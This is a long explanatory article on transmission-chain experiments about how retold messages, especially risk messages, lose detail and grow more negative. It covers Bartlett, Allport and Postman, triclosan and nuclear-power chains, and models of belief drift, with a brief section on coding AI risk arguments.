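# How Messages About Risk Change When They Are Retold: Transmission-Chain Experiments and Arguments About AI Risk

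## What is a transmission chain, and what did the early studies find?

A transmission chain, also called a diffusion chain, is a line of people or computer models in which each member receives a message from the one before and passes on a version of it. Psychologists have used the method for more than a century to study how stories, rumors and news change as people retell them. It works like the game Telephone, except that researchers record every version so they can see what each member left out or added.

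The method suits messages about risk because most people don't examine hazards themselves. They hear about a chemical, an epidemic or a new technology from somebody who heard about it from somebody else, and by then it may sound more dangerous than it did in the original message (amplification) or less dangerous (attenuation). Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm also spread this way. It is harder to say whether retelling changes them as it changes other material, and the answer depends partly on what a chain can measure.

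### The method, step by step

A chain begins when the researcher gives an original message, called the seed, to the first teller. A teller is anyone in the chain who passes a message on. The first teller reads or hears the seed, hands it back, and after a pause of a few seconds to half an hour writes or speaks a version of it. That version goes to the second teller, who never sees the seed and so cannot restore what the first teller lost. The second teller's version then goes to the third. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes this standard design, in which each participant learns from the preceding participant's output, and defends its simplicity, although people outside the laboratory often learn from several others.

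Tellers who are asked to repeat everything accurately are doing a memory task, while those who may say whatever seems worth saying are also choosing what to pass on. When a detail disappears in the second case, the researcher cannot tell from the text alone whether the teller forgot it or thought it dull. Chance also affects the results, since one eccentric teller early in the chain alters every later version, so researchers usually start several chains from the same original message and look for changes that recur.

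Researchers then code the messages. They divide the seed into separate pieces of information, which together make up the message content, and check each later version for each piece. They need a rule for doubtful cases, such as whether "boat" counts as a surviving "canoe", and can test whether the rule is clear enough by having two coders apply it independently. A second measure, the message signal, is the share of a message's evaluative statements that are negative, from 0 if all of them are favorable to the subject to 1 if all are unfavorable.

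The two measures can diverge. Suppose the seed reads: "A new sweetener is on sale. It has no calories, costs half as much as sugar and does not harm teeth. About two in every thousand users get headaches from it." It contains six pieces of information: that the sweetener is on sale, its three advantages, the headaches and their frequency. The third teller says, "There's a new sweetener that's cheap, but it gives people headaches." The sixth says, "That new sweetener gives you headaches."

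| Version | Pieces of information | Favorable statements | Unfavorable statements | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third teller | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sixth teller | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The signal has risen from 0.25 to 1 through omission alone, without any teller adding a new danger. The tellers also dropped the frequency early, which listeners could have used to judge how much to worry. The signal is a crude measure, because "It gives you headaches" and "it kills people" each count as one unfavorable statement. A message can therefore become far more frightening while its signal stays the same.

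### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method famous. He ran most of his experiments on remembering during the 1910s and published them as a book, *Remembering*, in 1932. According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), Bartlett got the idea of a chain from the mathematician Norbert Wiener while the two were on a walk. He called the method serial reproduction, to distinguish it from repeated reproduction, in which the same person recalls the same material repeatedly at longer and longer intervals.

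Bartlett was at first interested in a question from anthropology, rather than in memory for its own sake. He wanted to know what happens to a story or a design when it passes from one culture into another, so he chose odd material. *Misremembering Bartlett* (Ost and Costall, 2002) quotes him explaining that he wanted folk stories from a social world very different from his subjects' own, with features likely to change in transmission. He also used newspaper reports, passages of argument and drawings.

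The best known of the stories is "The War of the Ghosts", which the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe invite them on a raid, and one goes. During the fighting, a warrior says the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. This text was already a retelling, because Boas had smoothed the English and Bartlett had cut a few phrases he seems to have thought too coarse for his readers.

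Each subject read the story twice at an ordinary pace, waited between 15 and 30 minutes and wrote it out for the next subject. In one chain that Wagoner reproduces, the "something black" of the original becomes a black thing that rushes from the man's mouth, then one that flies out, then his soul fleeing black from his mouth. In the next version the soul is no longer black and simply passes out. It then becomes a spirit that leaves this world, and in the last version the man just dies. Each teller makes the puzzling image slightly more like something an English reader already knew, and once it has become a stock phrase for dying, there is little reason to keep it.

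Bartlett used the term rationalization for this kind of change, in which a teller gives strange material a familiar setting or explanation, often without noticing. For example, seal hunting became fishing and canoes became boats. He also found that titles and proper names tended to disappear, and that numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. One incident often became dominant, and the rest of the story was rearranged around it. Tellers sometimes reversed an opinion outright. Stories gained explanatory links between their events, but passages of argument lost such links and shrank to a bald statement of conventional opinion. This last result is directly relevant to any attempt to pass on an argument for worrying about something.

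Bartlett explained these results with what he called a schema, an active organization of a person's past reactions and experience. A reader remembers a general impression of the story and a few striking details, and rebuilds the rest from what such stories are usually like. When retelling it, the reader drops the parts that don't fit the schema or alters them until they do, so a story that already fits changes little.

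How much weight can these experiments bear? Bartlett varied his procedure as he went along, used many personal friends as subjects, printed selected chains in full and offered no statistics. Wagoner quotes the memory researcher Henry Roediger's complaint that the book contains "not one true experiment" in the modern sense, and replies that in the 1910s psychologists commonly reasoned from single cases studied closely. Both points seem fair. Full texts let a reader watch a change happen, which averages do not. But they cannot show how often it happens, or whether a different group of Cambridge acquaintances would have produced it. Ost and Costall add that Bartlett sometimes overstated his own case, and that textbooks have followed him in treating memory as always unreliable. He had picked material that invited change, and his theory implies that familiar material should survive rather better.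 (He did try some familiar material, and it changed as well.)

### Attempts to repeat Bartlett's results

Later studies used tighter procedures and got mixed results, partly because researchers disagreed about what they were looking for. In 1959, as Wagoner reports, the psychologist Paul rewrote "The War of the Ghosts" with the missing connections filled in and found that people reproduced it more accurately than the original. They did better still with a story about secretaries, which had familiar people and actions. Both results fit the schema account. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson told participants to write down only what they were sure they remembered. They found few errors and suggested that Bartlett's subjects had been filling gaps with guesswork. However, their participants wrote immediately after hearing the story, and the coding counted only extreme departures from the text. It ignored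 omissions and substitutions such as "boat" for "canoe", and so excluded most of what Bartlett had described.

The next important test was of repeated reproduction, in which one person recalls the same story several times. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, had people study a story and recall it after 15 minutes, after a week and, if the researchers could still reach them, after six months. People forgot more as time passed, and a growing proportion of what they recalled was distorted. According to Wagoner, strict instructions made a difference at the first test but not a week later, which is evidence against the guesswork explanation.

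*Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared the two procedures directly, using lists of words that all relate to one missing word, as "bed", "rest" and "dream" relate to "sleep". People often recall the missing word as if they had seen it. The number of genuine words held steady when one person recalled a list several times, but fell sharply when the list passed from person to person. Along these chains, the false word turned up about as often as before, so its share of the message grew with every link. As with the sweetener, a chain can become less accurate overall even if no one invents more than the person before them, because true material is lost while the error remains.

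### Allport and Postman's rumor chains

The method became useful for studying rumors during the Second World War. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumors spread through the United States that the fleet no longer existed and that Hawaii was in Japanese hands. When a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, the story changed until it was about an American ship torpedoed with thousands of nurses on board. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman tried to reproduce such changes in experiments. They described the work in a short 1945 paper, which Schramm (1954) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and in a 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*.

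They showed an audience a slide of a busy scene, such as a battle or a street, while six or seven subjects who had not seen it waited in another room. The first subject came in, stood out of sight of the screen, and listened while the experimenter or a member of the audience described the picture in about twenty details. A second subject then entered, and the first repeated the description as accurately as possible. The second told a third, and so on, while the audience compared each version with the slide. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, schoolchildren and police officials.

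About 70 percent of the details disappeared over five or six retellings, although hardly any time passed between hearing and telling. From a description with twenty details, that leaves about six. The loss was steepest at the start and then levelled off, so the last two versions were more alike than any earlier pair. Allport and Postman reasonably attributed this to short, crisp statements being easy to repeat word for word. The 70 percent figure should not be treated as a constant of human conversation, because it comes from 11 experiments, and Allport and Postman found that subjects without an audience gave on average twice as many details as subjects with one.

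They sorted the changes under three terms that researchers still use.

- **Leveling** is the loss of details, which makes a message shorter and easier to grasp and tell.
- **Sharpening** is the growing prominence of the details that remain. One large figure in a picture became four, and the unusual word "remonstrate" survived a whole chain unchanged.
- **Assimilation** is the reshaping of details to fit what tellers expect, or what interests them. A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where drugstores usually are. A Red Cross truck that carried explosives in the picture carried medical supplies in the telling.

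Sharpening is largely what leveling leaves behind, and Allport and Postman called one the reciprocal of the other. Messages in their chains shrank, and nearly all the exaggeration they saw was the enlargement of something already in the picture. They used leveling and sharpening to argue against the popular idea that a rumor grows like a snowball. A message can therefore become more alarming as it loses most of its content.

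### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman also proposed in their paper that rumors circulate in proportion to the importance of a subject and its ambiguity in people's lives. Their book turned this rule into a formula, R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because the factors are multiplied, there should be no rumor if either one is zero.

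Their evidence came mainly from the war. The attack on Pearl Harbor was important and its details were unclear, and rumors about it spread across the country. In February 1942, 68 percent of about 200 college students believed that the losses there exceeded the official figure. President Roosevelt then denied the rumors in a broadcast. In a second, similar group of students, about 44 percent of those who knew of the speech believed the rumors, compared with about two thirds of those who did not. These results loosely fit the rule, but the survey measured belief rather than circulation, and the students who knew of the speech may have differed from the rest to begin with.

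The laboratory chains cannot test the rule, because the subjects passed the message on at an experimenter's request, whether or not it mattered to them. The paper also didn't measure importance or ambiguity numerically, and without such measurements nobody can tell whether the two multiply or add. Schachter and Burdick (1955) came closer to a test in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, by planting a rumor among people outside the laboratory. When people were generally unsure what was going on, the rumor spread far more and prompted far more speculation if the issue was important to them. This supports the part of the rule about importance.

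In the same experiment, the planted rumor showed no distortion, unlike the messages in the chains. Allport and Postman had expected real rumors to be distorted more than laboratory ones. They listed five differences between their set-up and ordinary rumor (the audience, the demand for accuracy, the ban on questions, the short delay and the lack of any personal stake) and argued that all except the ban on questions made laboratory versions more faithful. One field test cannot settle the matter, but the ban on questions may be more important than they supposed, since people who can question each other can also correct each other. The planted rumor may also have been short enough to repeat exactly.

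### The razor on the subway train

The most famous result from these chains is also the one that later writers most often get wrong. It came from a picture of a subway car in which a white man holding a razor was arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand, and several of these reports had him threatening the white man with it. Allport and Postman interpreted this change as assimilation to a stereotype. They wrote that it might reflect hatred and fear, but could equally occur in people with no such feelings who were repeating a cliché.

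The literature on eyewitness testimony came to cite the experiment as a demonstration that people who see an event will misperceive or misremember it to suit their prejudices. Treadway and McCloskey traced this error through that literature in *Cite unseen* (1987), and in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989) they argued that the widely cited claim about eyewitnesses rests on inaccurate accounts of the study. In the original procedure, the tellers had not seen the picture and worked from a spoken description. The figure of "more than half" refers to the last report in a line of six or seven people, so it is a finding about hearsay. A study of eyewitnesses has to show the scene to everyone it questions. Boon and Davies (1987) did this in *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, where all 107 students watched slides of a knife attack on the London Underground.

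Later accounts have kept repeating the mistakes. A textbook caption headed *Spreading Rumors* tells students that over several retellings people's memories came to fit racial stereotypes, until they remembered the man with the razor as Black. The caption leaves out the words "more than half", making a frequent outcome sound like the only one. Even Wagoner, in a history largely about how later psychologists altered Bartlett's methods, writes that Allport and Postman showed the picture to the first subject. Allport and Postman's terms "leveling" and "sharpening" describe rather well how accounts of their own study changed, as retellings dropped the qualification and emphasized the razor. The retellings also made the procedure more like the kind of memory experiment that readers expected.

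### AI risk arguments

Most of the material in these early chains was narrative or description, whereas an AI risk argument offers premises in support of a conclusion about how likely or how serious harm from AI is. Suppose a speaker argues that companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue only the goals their makers intend, and that a highly capable system with the wrong goals could do great damage before anyone managed to stop it. The speaker concludes that building such systems carries a serious risk of catastrophe. A listener may reject any of the premises, or accept all three and still think the conclusion too strong, because "could" in the third premise doesn't specify how probable the damage is. To follow an argument like this down a chain, a researcher would have to code the premises,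 the conclusion, the words that express likelihood, and the links between the premises and the conclusion. A teller who passes on only "AI is going to be a catastrophe" has left out the reasons given for the claim.

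## Do messages about a risk become more alarming as they are retold?

Several researchers have answered yes since 2015, when the first chain experiment on risk information appeared. However, "more alarming" can mean that a retold message contains a larger share of negative statements than the original, or that it leaves people more worried than the original would have. Researchers also sometimes treat a loss of accuracy as part of the same change. In the sweetener example, the sixth teller's message was wholly negative, but it was true of some users, and the example does not show whether it worried anyone. An experiment that measures one of these changes may provide no evidence of the others.

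### The triclosan chains

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports on 15 chains in which people talked about triclosan, an antibacterial agent of disputed safety found in many everyday products. Only one participant had heard of it, and that person couldn't answer basic questions about it. The researchers invited 12 people to each session, but some did not turn up, so the chains had 7 to 12 members. The analysis covered only the first ten members of each chain.

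The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles on a screen. The researchers shut down the computer and brought in the second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first person then left, the third came in, and the second passed on what they had learned. Unlike the subjects in Allport and Postman's rumor chains, these participants could ask whatever they wanted, but their messages still shrank and changed.

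Moussaïd and his co-authors used the transcripts to list 61 units of information, such as a suspected side effect in mice, a personal anecdote or a product that contains triclosan. In the chain they describe in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Only 13 of these reached the next position and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. Later speakers introduced seven new units, two of which lasted to the end, so the final message had five units.

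Across the 15 chains, the most information was lost at the first two positions. After that, each remaining unit of information had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step. The researchers found no significant difference between kinds of information, so side effects were apparently no more likely to survive than anecdotes or facts about where triclosan is found. This is a little surprising if people selectively remember dangers, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

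The chains also became less alike. For every pair of chains, the researchers calculated the proportion of units in one message that were missing from the other. This averaged 0.53 at the first position and 0.87 at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and another on environmental damage.

Some of this divergence would occur even if units were lost at random, because short messages share a smaller proportion of their content by chance. If each message were a random selection from the 61 units, two messages of 30 units would differ by 0.51 on average (1 − 30/61), and two messages of five units by 0.92 (1 − 5/61). Those are the lengths of the first and last messages in the chain described above, which Moussaïd and his co-authors call typical. The observed figures are close to what random loss would produce, and the last messages, if anything, overlap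 slightly more than that. Two people at the ends of different chains would have heard different things about triclosan, but the figures don't show that each chain was moving in its own direction.

The evidence for amplification comes from the balance of negative and positive sentences in the messages. Two coders independently labeled each sentence from the better-informed speaker as negative, positive or neutral toward triclosan. All three kinds became rarer along the chain, and positive sentences declined fastest. The researchers described the decline with curves of the form p<sup>−e</sup>, where p is the position in the chain and a larger e means a steeper fall. The value of e was 0.96 for positive sentences, 0.62 for negative ones and 0.57 for all sentences. By these curves, the tenth speaker produced about 11 percent as many positive sentences as the first and about 24 percent as many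 negative ones, so the ratio of negative to positive sentences roughly doubled. Most speakers shifted the balance toward harm, but some shifted it the other way, depending partly on their own opinion of the risk.

The same curves also show that the total number of sentences fell to about 27 percent of its starting value, and that negative sentences made up a slightly smaller share of the whole conversation at the end than at the beginning. The signal still rose because it excludes neutral sentences and because reassurance disappeared faster than warnings. It is hard to say whether this makes a conversation more frightening without asking the listener.

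### How negative were the articles?

Whether the chains amplified the risk depends on how negative the original articles were. Moussaïd and his co-authors took the six articles from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan" and described them as presenting alternative views. In *How Does Risk Perception Change over the Course of Communication Chains?*, a video talk about the experiment, Gaissmaier calls them a "balanced overview" of the chemical.

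Later coding of the articles does not support that description. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, used the same six articles in an adapted version of the experiment. Their coders classed 36 percent of the statements as negative, 9 percent as positive and the rest as neutral, which gave a signal of 0.81. Negative statements outnumbered positive ones by about four to one, even though the sources represented different sides, including Greenpeace, a Canadian environmental group and a cosmetics trade association.

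Popovic and her co-authors had each participant read the articles and write a message for someone else, so their study covers only the first link of a chain. In the control group, which did no stressful task beforehand, 43 percent of the statements were negative and 13 percent positive, a signal of about 0.77. The signal was about 0.73 in the group that did the stressful task. People left out much of the neutral material, but the balance of what remained was slightly less negative than in the articles, so by this measure the first retelling weakened the message about the risk.

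Moussaïd and his co-authors measured the decline in positive and negative sentences from the first speaker onward, which leaves out the step from the articles to the first speaker. If their first speakers also began at about 0.77, a doubling of the ratio would take the tenth speakers to about 0.88, or 0.07 above the articles themselves. This calculation is rough because one experiment used conversation and the other used writing. The articles also started at 0.81, so the figure could not rise much further.

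In the triclosan chains, a mostly negative message lost what little reassuring content it had. This is not direct evidence that a balanced message would become alarming. The study's computer simulation does produce that change in some conditions, but the result depends on assumptions about what the tellers already believe.

### Nuclear power and food additives

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, gave the first person in each chain four documents about either nuclear energy or food additives. Each set contained about 1,500 words, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, so the seed's signal was 0.5. They chose nuclear energy as a dread risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic's category for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. They chose food additives as the less dreaded topic, and participants' ratings confirmed the difference.

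The 154 participants, recruited around the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, wrote their messages online and never met. Each topic had seven chains. On average, 74 percent of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy and 65 percent of those about food additives were negative, well above the 50 percent in the articles. Messages from the fifth position onward were significantly more negative than earlier ones. This is better evidence of amplification than the triclosan chains provide, because the articles were balanced.

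The original text was balanced only in its number of positive and negative statements. One positive statement was that the average nuclear plant pays about $16 million a year in state and local taxes. The negative ones described a pine forest that dried up and died around Chernobyl, and river fish too radioactive to eat. A reader with no feelings about nuclear power might remember the fish and forget the taxes. The coding of the retellings has the same weakness, since "Remember Chernobyl?" and a remark that Germany is reducing its nuclear output each count as one negative statement.

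The researchers also did not include a direct-summary control, which is a summary of the same length written directly from the original. Anyone who has to reduce 1,500 words to a few sentences may put the dangers first. Without this control, it is difficult to tell how much of the change came from retelling the message and how much from shortening it.

Jagiello and Hills also concluded that negativity increased faster for the dreaded topic, but their results don't show this. They found that position in the chain had a significant effect on the nuclear messages but not on those about food additives, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ. That would require a significant interaction between topic and position, and the interaction they tested was far from significant (p = 0.622). The two topics did differ by nine percentage points in average negativity, but that difference may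 have been there from the first messages onward.

The evidence for even that difference is probably weaker than the published p-values suggest, because the statistical tests treated the 154 messages as independent observations. Each teller after the first worked from somebody else's message, so one gloomy person in second position could make all nine later messages in that chain more negative. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two groups of seven chains than one between two groups of 77 people.

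The experiment also used only one high-dread topic and one low-dread topic, so the effect of dread can't be separated from the effects of other differences between nuclear reactors and food coloring. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge this problem, note that both topics were already widely discussed, and suggest that future experiments use invented hazards.

### News stories and ambiguous events

*The Dynamics of Distortion* (Melumad, Meyer and Kim, 2021) reports a similar change in larger studies of news stories. Across ten experiments, more than 11,000 participants summarized news stories or other participants' summaries of them. With retelling, facts gradually gave way to opinions and interpretations, which tended to be negative. Melumad and colleagues call this change "disagreeable personalization." They measured it with both automated text analysis and human judges because they considered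 each method noisy, and the two methods agreed.

Their explanation is that people who think they know more than the recipient feel they should offer guidance, so they add opinions and use negative points to get attention, usually meaning to help. Transmission chains may be especially likely to produce this effect, because the teller has just read about the subject and the next person typically has not.

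According to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*, the drift appeared even when the original story was positive. This adds to the triclosan result because it means that tellers can do more than drop the reassuring parts of a story that was already negative. However, in *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, an interview with Grigorian and Ngoh, the three researchers explain that people tended to stress a product's positive details when these were more surprising than the negative ones. Successive summaries then became more favorable. If that is right, a story about a technology that everyone expects to be dangerous might become more positive as it is retold, provided that the good news is the unexpected part.

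Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, passed a story down 92 chains of four people each. Some of its events were clearly good, some were clearly bad, and others were ambiguous. Clearly bad events survived better than clearly good ones, and people interpreted the ambiguous events more negatively as the story moved down the chain. To give a made-up example, a story in which a doctor calls a patient back for a second test might become one in which the test is for cancer, and then one in which the patient has cancer.

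These are two different ways for a message to become more alarming. In the sweetener example, the balance changed only because tellers left things out, whereas resolving an ambiguity adds a danger that the original did not assert. Bebbington and her co-authors found that the two tended to occur together. They also showed the tellers videos meant to make some anxious and others calm, but anxiety did not increase how much negative material they passed on.

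This experiment had many more chains than either of the risk experiments, and its statistical model was of a kind that can allow for repeated observations. But the material was a story, and stories need problems to make a plot. Piers Kelly makes this point in *The sky is falling* (2017), the International Cognition and Culture Institute's discussion of the experiment, and asks what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. Listeners expect problems in fiction, but they will put up with a dull account if it is true. A public health notice doesn't quite fit this contrast, because its readers may not want a story at all.

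In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, a study of stories, negative emotional information was also among the material that survived best, while positive emotional information had no advantage. But the advantage of negative information may depend on the task. The chain experiments gave people something to retell, whereas most people outside a laboratory can choose not to retell a message. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* found that when US residents could choose which short texts to pass on, they more often picked positive and unexciting ones. A message may therefore become more negative each time someone retells it, even though people who would rather share something pleasant don't pass it on.

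### Showing tellers the original again

Jagiello and Hills tested whether showing people the original articles could correct distortion from retelling. They split each chain in two after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person received the fifth person's message and the original articles. In the other, the sixth person received only the message. Both branches then continued to the eighth person without the articles.

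Seeing the articles made the sixth message more accurate. Distortion affected 20 percent of statements when tellers saw the articles and 61 percent when they did not, a significant difference. Tellers who saw the articles also added much more material, introducing new statements at a rate of 78 percent, compared with 41 percent for those who did not. Omissions did not differ significantly.

The effect on negativity was much less clear. In the nuclear chains, sixth messages from both branches were significantly more negative than first messages, and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.157). In the food additive chains, none of these groups differed significantly. Jagiello and Hills concluded that returning to balanced information did not reduce negativity. They suggested that the sixth person had already learned from the fifth person's message what to look for, and so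 searched the articles for confirmation of the dangers and passed over the rest.

Seeing the articles may not reduce negativity, but the experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The comparison in the nuclear chains had only seven messages in each branch. At that size, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment. The test would usually miss a moderate but useful correction. The contrast with the first messages was weaker for tellers who had seen the articles (p = 0.004) than for those who had not (p = 0.0001), which hints that negativity in the first group may have moved part of the way back. The effect on distortion was easier to detect because it was large and because the researchers pooled the two topics, which gave them 14 messages in each branch.

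The treatment was also a weak form of correction. The sixth person had more to read, but nobody told them that the previous message was unbalanced, pointed out a mistake in it or asked for a fairer version. A fact-check, by contrast, identifies a particular claim and explains what is wrong with it.

Grigorian and Ngoh report that in the much larger series of news experiments, access to the original reduced the drift toward opinion and negativity but did not prevent it. The result of the fork is compatible with such a partial benefit, since seven chains could easily be too few to detect it. Melumad and her co-authors advise companies in a crisis to keep repeating their message and to watch how people retell it, but a single exposure to the original at the sixth link hardly tests that advice.

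Research on individual beliefs suggests why facts may be easier to correct than tone. Musolff (2026) found that false stories left a substantial residue in what people believed, but that this residue disappeared when neutral versions replaced the evaluative ones. People were also more confident in beliefs they had formed after false stories than after false numbers, even though those beliefs were further from what a rational reasoner would have concluded. Musolff did not study chains, but if the same thing happens along a chain, a teller might accept every correction to the facts and still repeat the attitude that came with the errors. Correcting a frightening story may then require changing its tone as well as its claims.

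### Are people more worried by the retold version?

Jagiello and Hills asked participants to rate how dangerous the subject seemed, both before and after taking part. The average rating rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale. People whose messages were more negative tended to change their ratings more, which is some evidence that negativity affects readers. The increase was about the same for both topics (p = 0.806 for the difference), even though the nuclear messages were more negative, so the proportion of negative statements is evidently not a direct measure of how much a message worries people.

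In the triclosan chains, too, listeners' opinions moved toward the signal of the message they heard, with a correlation of 0.55. However, participants did not know what triclosan was, so the researchers estimated their starting opinions from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics, and some of the apparent shift may come from the change of question. Final opinions varied widely between people and did not rise steadily along the chain as the signal did.

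People who become more concerned after hearing a retold message might have become just as concerned after reading the original. In the experiment by Popovic and colleagues, concern rose by 23 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, which read the triclosan articles directly. This cannot be compared with the 13 points in the other experiment, because the subjects and the questions were different. A fair test of whether retelling makes the message more alarming would give the articles to one group and the tenth teller's message to another, then ask both the same questions. Neither the triclosan team nor Jagiello and Hills reported such a comparison.

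The closest evidence comes from research on emotion in stories. *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* (He, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 25,728 retellings over three steps. Each original story led up to a happy, sad, embarrassing, disgusting or risky situation, such as someone crossing an icy bridge or investing borrowed money in a start-up. More than 5,000 other people rated the intensity of the originals and retellings from 0 to 7, and the researchers trained a language model on these ratings to track the emotions.

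The stories shrank from an average of 183 words to 50 but largely kept their emotional character. Risk and disgust were the least well preserved of the five. This counts against the idea that a sense of danger always survives retelling even when other content is lost, although a poorly preserved risk could have become either stronger or weaker. The stories were also about one character's troubles, so the results may not apply to messages about a hazard that threatens the reader.

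*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment with similar methods. It used three short stories, each with seven endings that ranged from predictable to astonishing. After three retellings, readers found the stories about as surprising as the originals, even when the surprising event had changed or disappeared. Tellers had apparently found other ways to produce the same reaction. If worry works like surprise, a retelling could get most of the facts about a hazard wrong and still frighten people about as much as the original.

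Negative language can even make a hazard seem smaller. In their interview with Grigorian and Ngoh, Melumad and her co-authors imagine two groups of people who hear the same official report about vaccines. Those who favor vaccination retell it as dire warnings about the disease, while those who oppose it dismiss the threat. Both retellings become more negative in tone, but only the first makes the disease sound more dangerous.

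## Does retelling push messages toward alarm or toward what the tellers already believe?

The messages about triclosan and nuclear power became more negative as people retold them, and there are two possible explanations. People may find dangers more memorable or more worth mentioning than benefits, whatever they think of the subject. Or they may change each message to fit their prior, meaning what they believed before they heard it. Someone who distrusts chemicals would then drop the reassuring parts of a message about triclosan, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would drop the warnings.

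A pull toward the negative and a pull toward prior beliefs would both make a balanced message more alarming in a worried group, so an experiment on worried people can't separate the two effects. In an unworried group, the first would still make the message more alarming, but the second would make it more reassuring. If the pull toward the negative is stronger, retelling should exaggerate nearly every risk, but if the pull toward prior beliefs is stronger, retelling should weaken any new warning that most people find hard to believe.

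### A model in which tellers bend the message

Moussaïd and colleagues built their computer simulation on priors. Each teller has a belief about the risk, from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and changes it on receiving a message:

new belief = prior + s × (signal − prior)

The influence factor, s, is 0 for someone who ignores the message and 1 for someone who adopts its signal as a belief. Moussaïd and his co-authors estimated it at about 0.45 from their participants' ratings. The average prior in their experiment was 0.65. A teller with that prior who hears a balanced message (0.5) moves to 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.65), or about 0.58. The teller is now a little less worried, but still more worried than the message would justify.

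The line the researchers fitted to the ratings also had a constant of −0.14, which the model drops. Taken literally, the constant means that a message exactly matching a listener's opinion would lower that opinion by 0.14, so the teller in the example would end at 0.44 instead of 0.58. The constant may only reflect the change of question between the two ratings. It may also mean that a rating of danger and a share of negative statements are different quantities, so that 0.5 on one scale need not correspond to 0.5 on the other. Such a mismatch would matter because the model's results depend heavily on which side of 0.5 a belief falls.

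After updating, the teller passes on a slightly altered message, a step that the researchers call mutation. The number of negative statements rises by one with a probability equal to the teller's new belief, and otherwise falls by one. The number of positive statements follows the opposite odds. (The preprint prints these probabilities the wrong way round, so that worried tellers would add reassurance. This must be a slip, because in the simulations that it describes, worried groups make a neutral message more alarming.)

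A teller at 0.58 who receives ten statements of each kind will on average pass on about 10.2 negative and 9.8 positive ones. The next teller therefore becomes slightly more worried and tilts the message slightly further. If everyone in the chain has a prior of 0.65, the tenth teller passes on about 12 negative statements and 8 positive ones. When Moussaïd and his co-authors ran their chains for 50 steps, the signal became either strongly negative or strongly positive.

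The mutation rule keeps the signal from settling at 0.65. A teller who believes 0.65 will usually add a warning even to a message that is already 90 percent negative, whereas a person trying to express that belief would presumably tone the message down. The drift continues until the positive statements run out and the signal reaches 1. Beliefs are then 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.81, so the group is more worried than it was at the start. The same group could also end up reassured if it receives a message with a signal below about 0.32. Its beliefs then fall below 0.5, its members begin removing warnings, and the signal moves toward 0. Even a neutral message in a neutral group can drift in either direction by chance.

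The simulated polarization therefore follows from an assumption about how people edit messages, and the experiment only weakly supports that assumption. Moussaïd and his co-authors gave their simulated tellers the same spread of priors as their participants and found no significant difference between simulated and real signals at the tenth position (p = 0.57), or between simulated and real beliefs (p = 0.08). But only ten of the 15 chains had a tenth member, and with so few chains, many wrong models would also show no significant difference. The simulated messages also stay roughly the same length as long as they contain both kinds of statement, while the real ones lost nearly three quarters of their sentences.

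The model reproduces the growing negativity of the triclosan chains without including a general preference for bad news. This is not evidence against such a preference, because the participants were mildly worried on average (their mean prior was 0.65). Both a preference for bad news and a shift toward what they already believed would have made their messages more negative.

### Chains that settle at the prior

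Research on iterated learning suggests instead that a chain settles at the tellers' prior beliefs without overshooting them. In iterated learning, each person learns from what the previous person produced and then produces material for the next. Linguists developed the idea to explain how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what happens if every learner is Bayesian, meaning that each combines a prior probability with the evidence to reach a new probability, the posterior.

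For example, suppose a product is either dangerous or safe, and every teller initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is dangerous. Tellers say what they believe, but the message comes out wrong 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing "dangerous" raises the probability from 20 to 69 percent, and hearing "safe" lowers it to about 3 percent. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample from the posterior, which means they choose a belief at random according to these updated probabilities. Out of every 100 such tellers who hear "dangerous", about 69 come to believe it.

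If the first teller is convinced that the product is dangerous, the second has a 63 percent chance of believing it, the third 43 percent, the fourth 32 percent and the sixth 23 percent. The chance settles at 20 percent, which is the prior. It would also settle there if the first teller were convinced that the product was safe, so the original message makes no difference in the long run.

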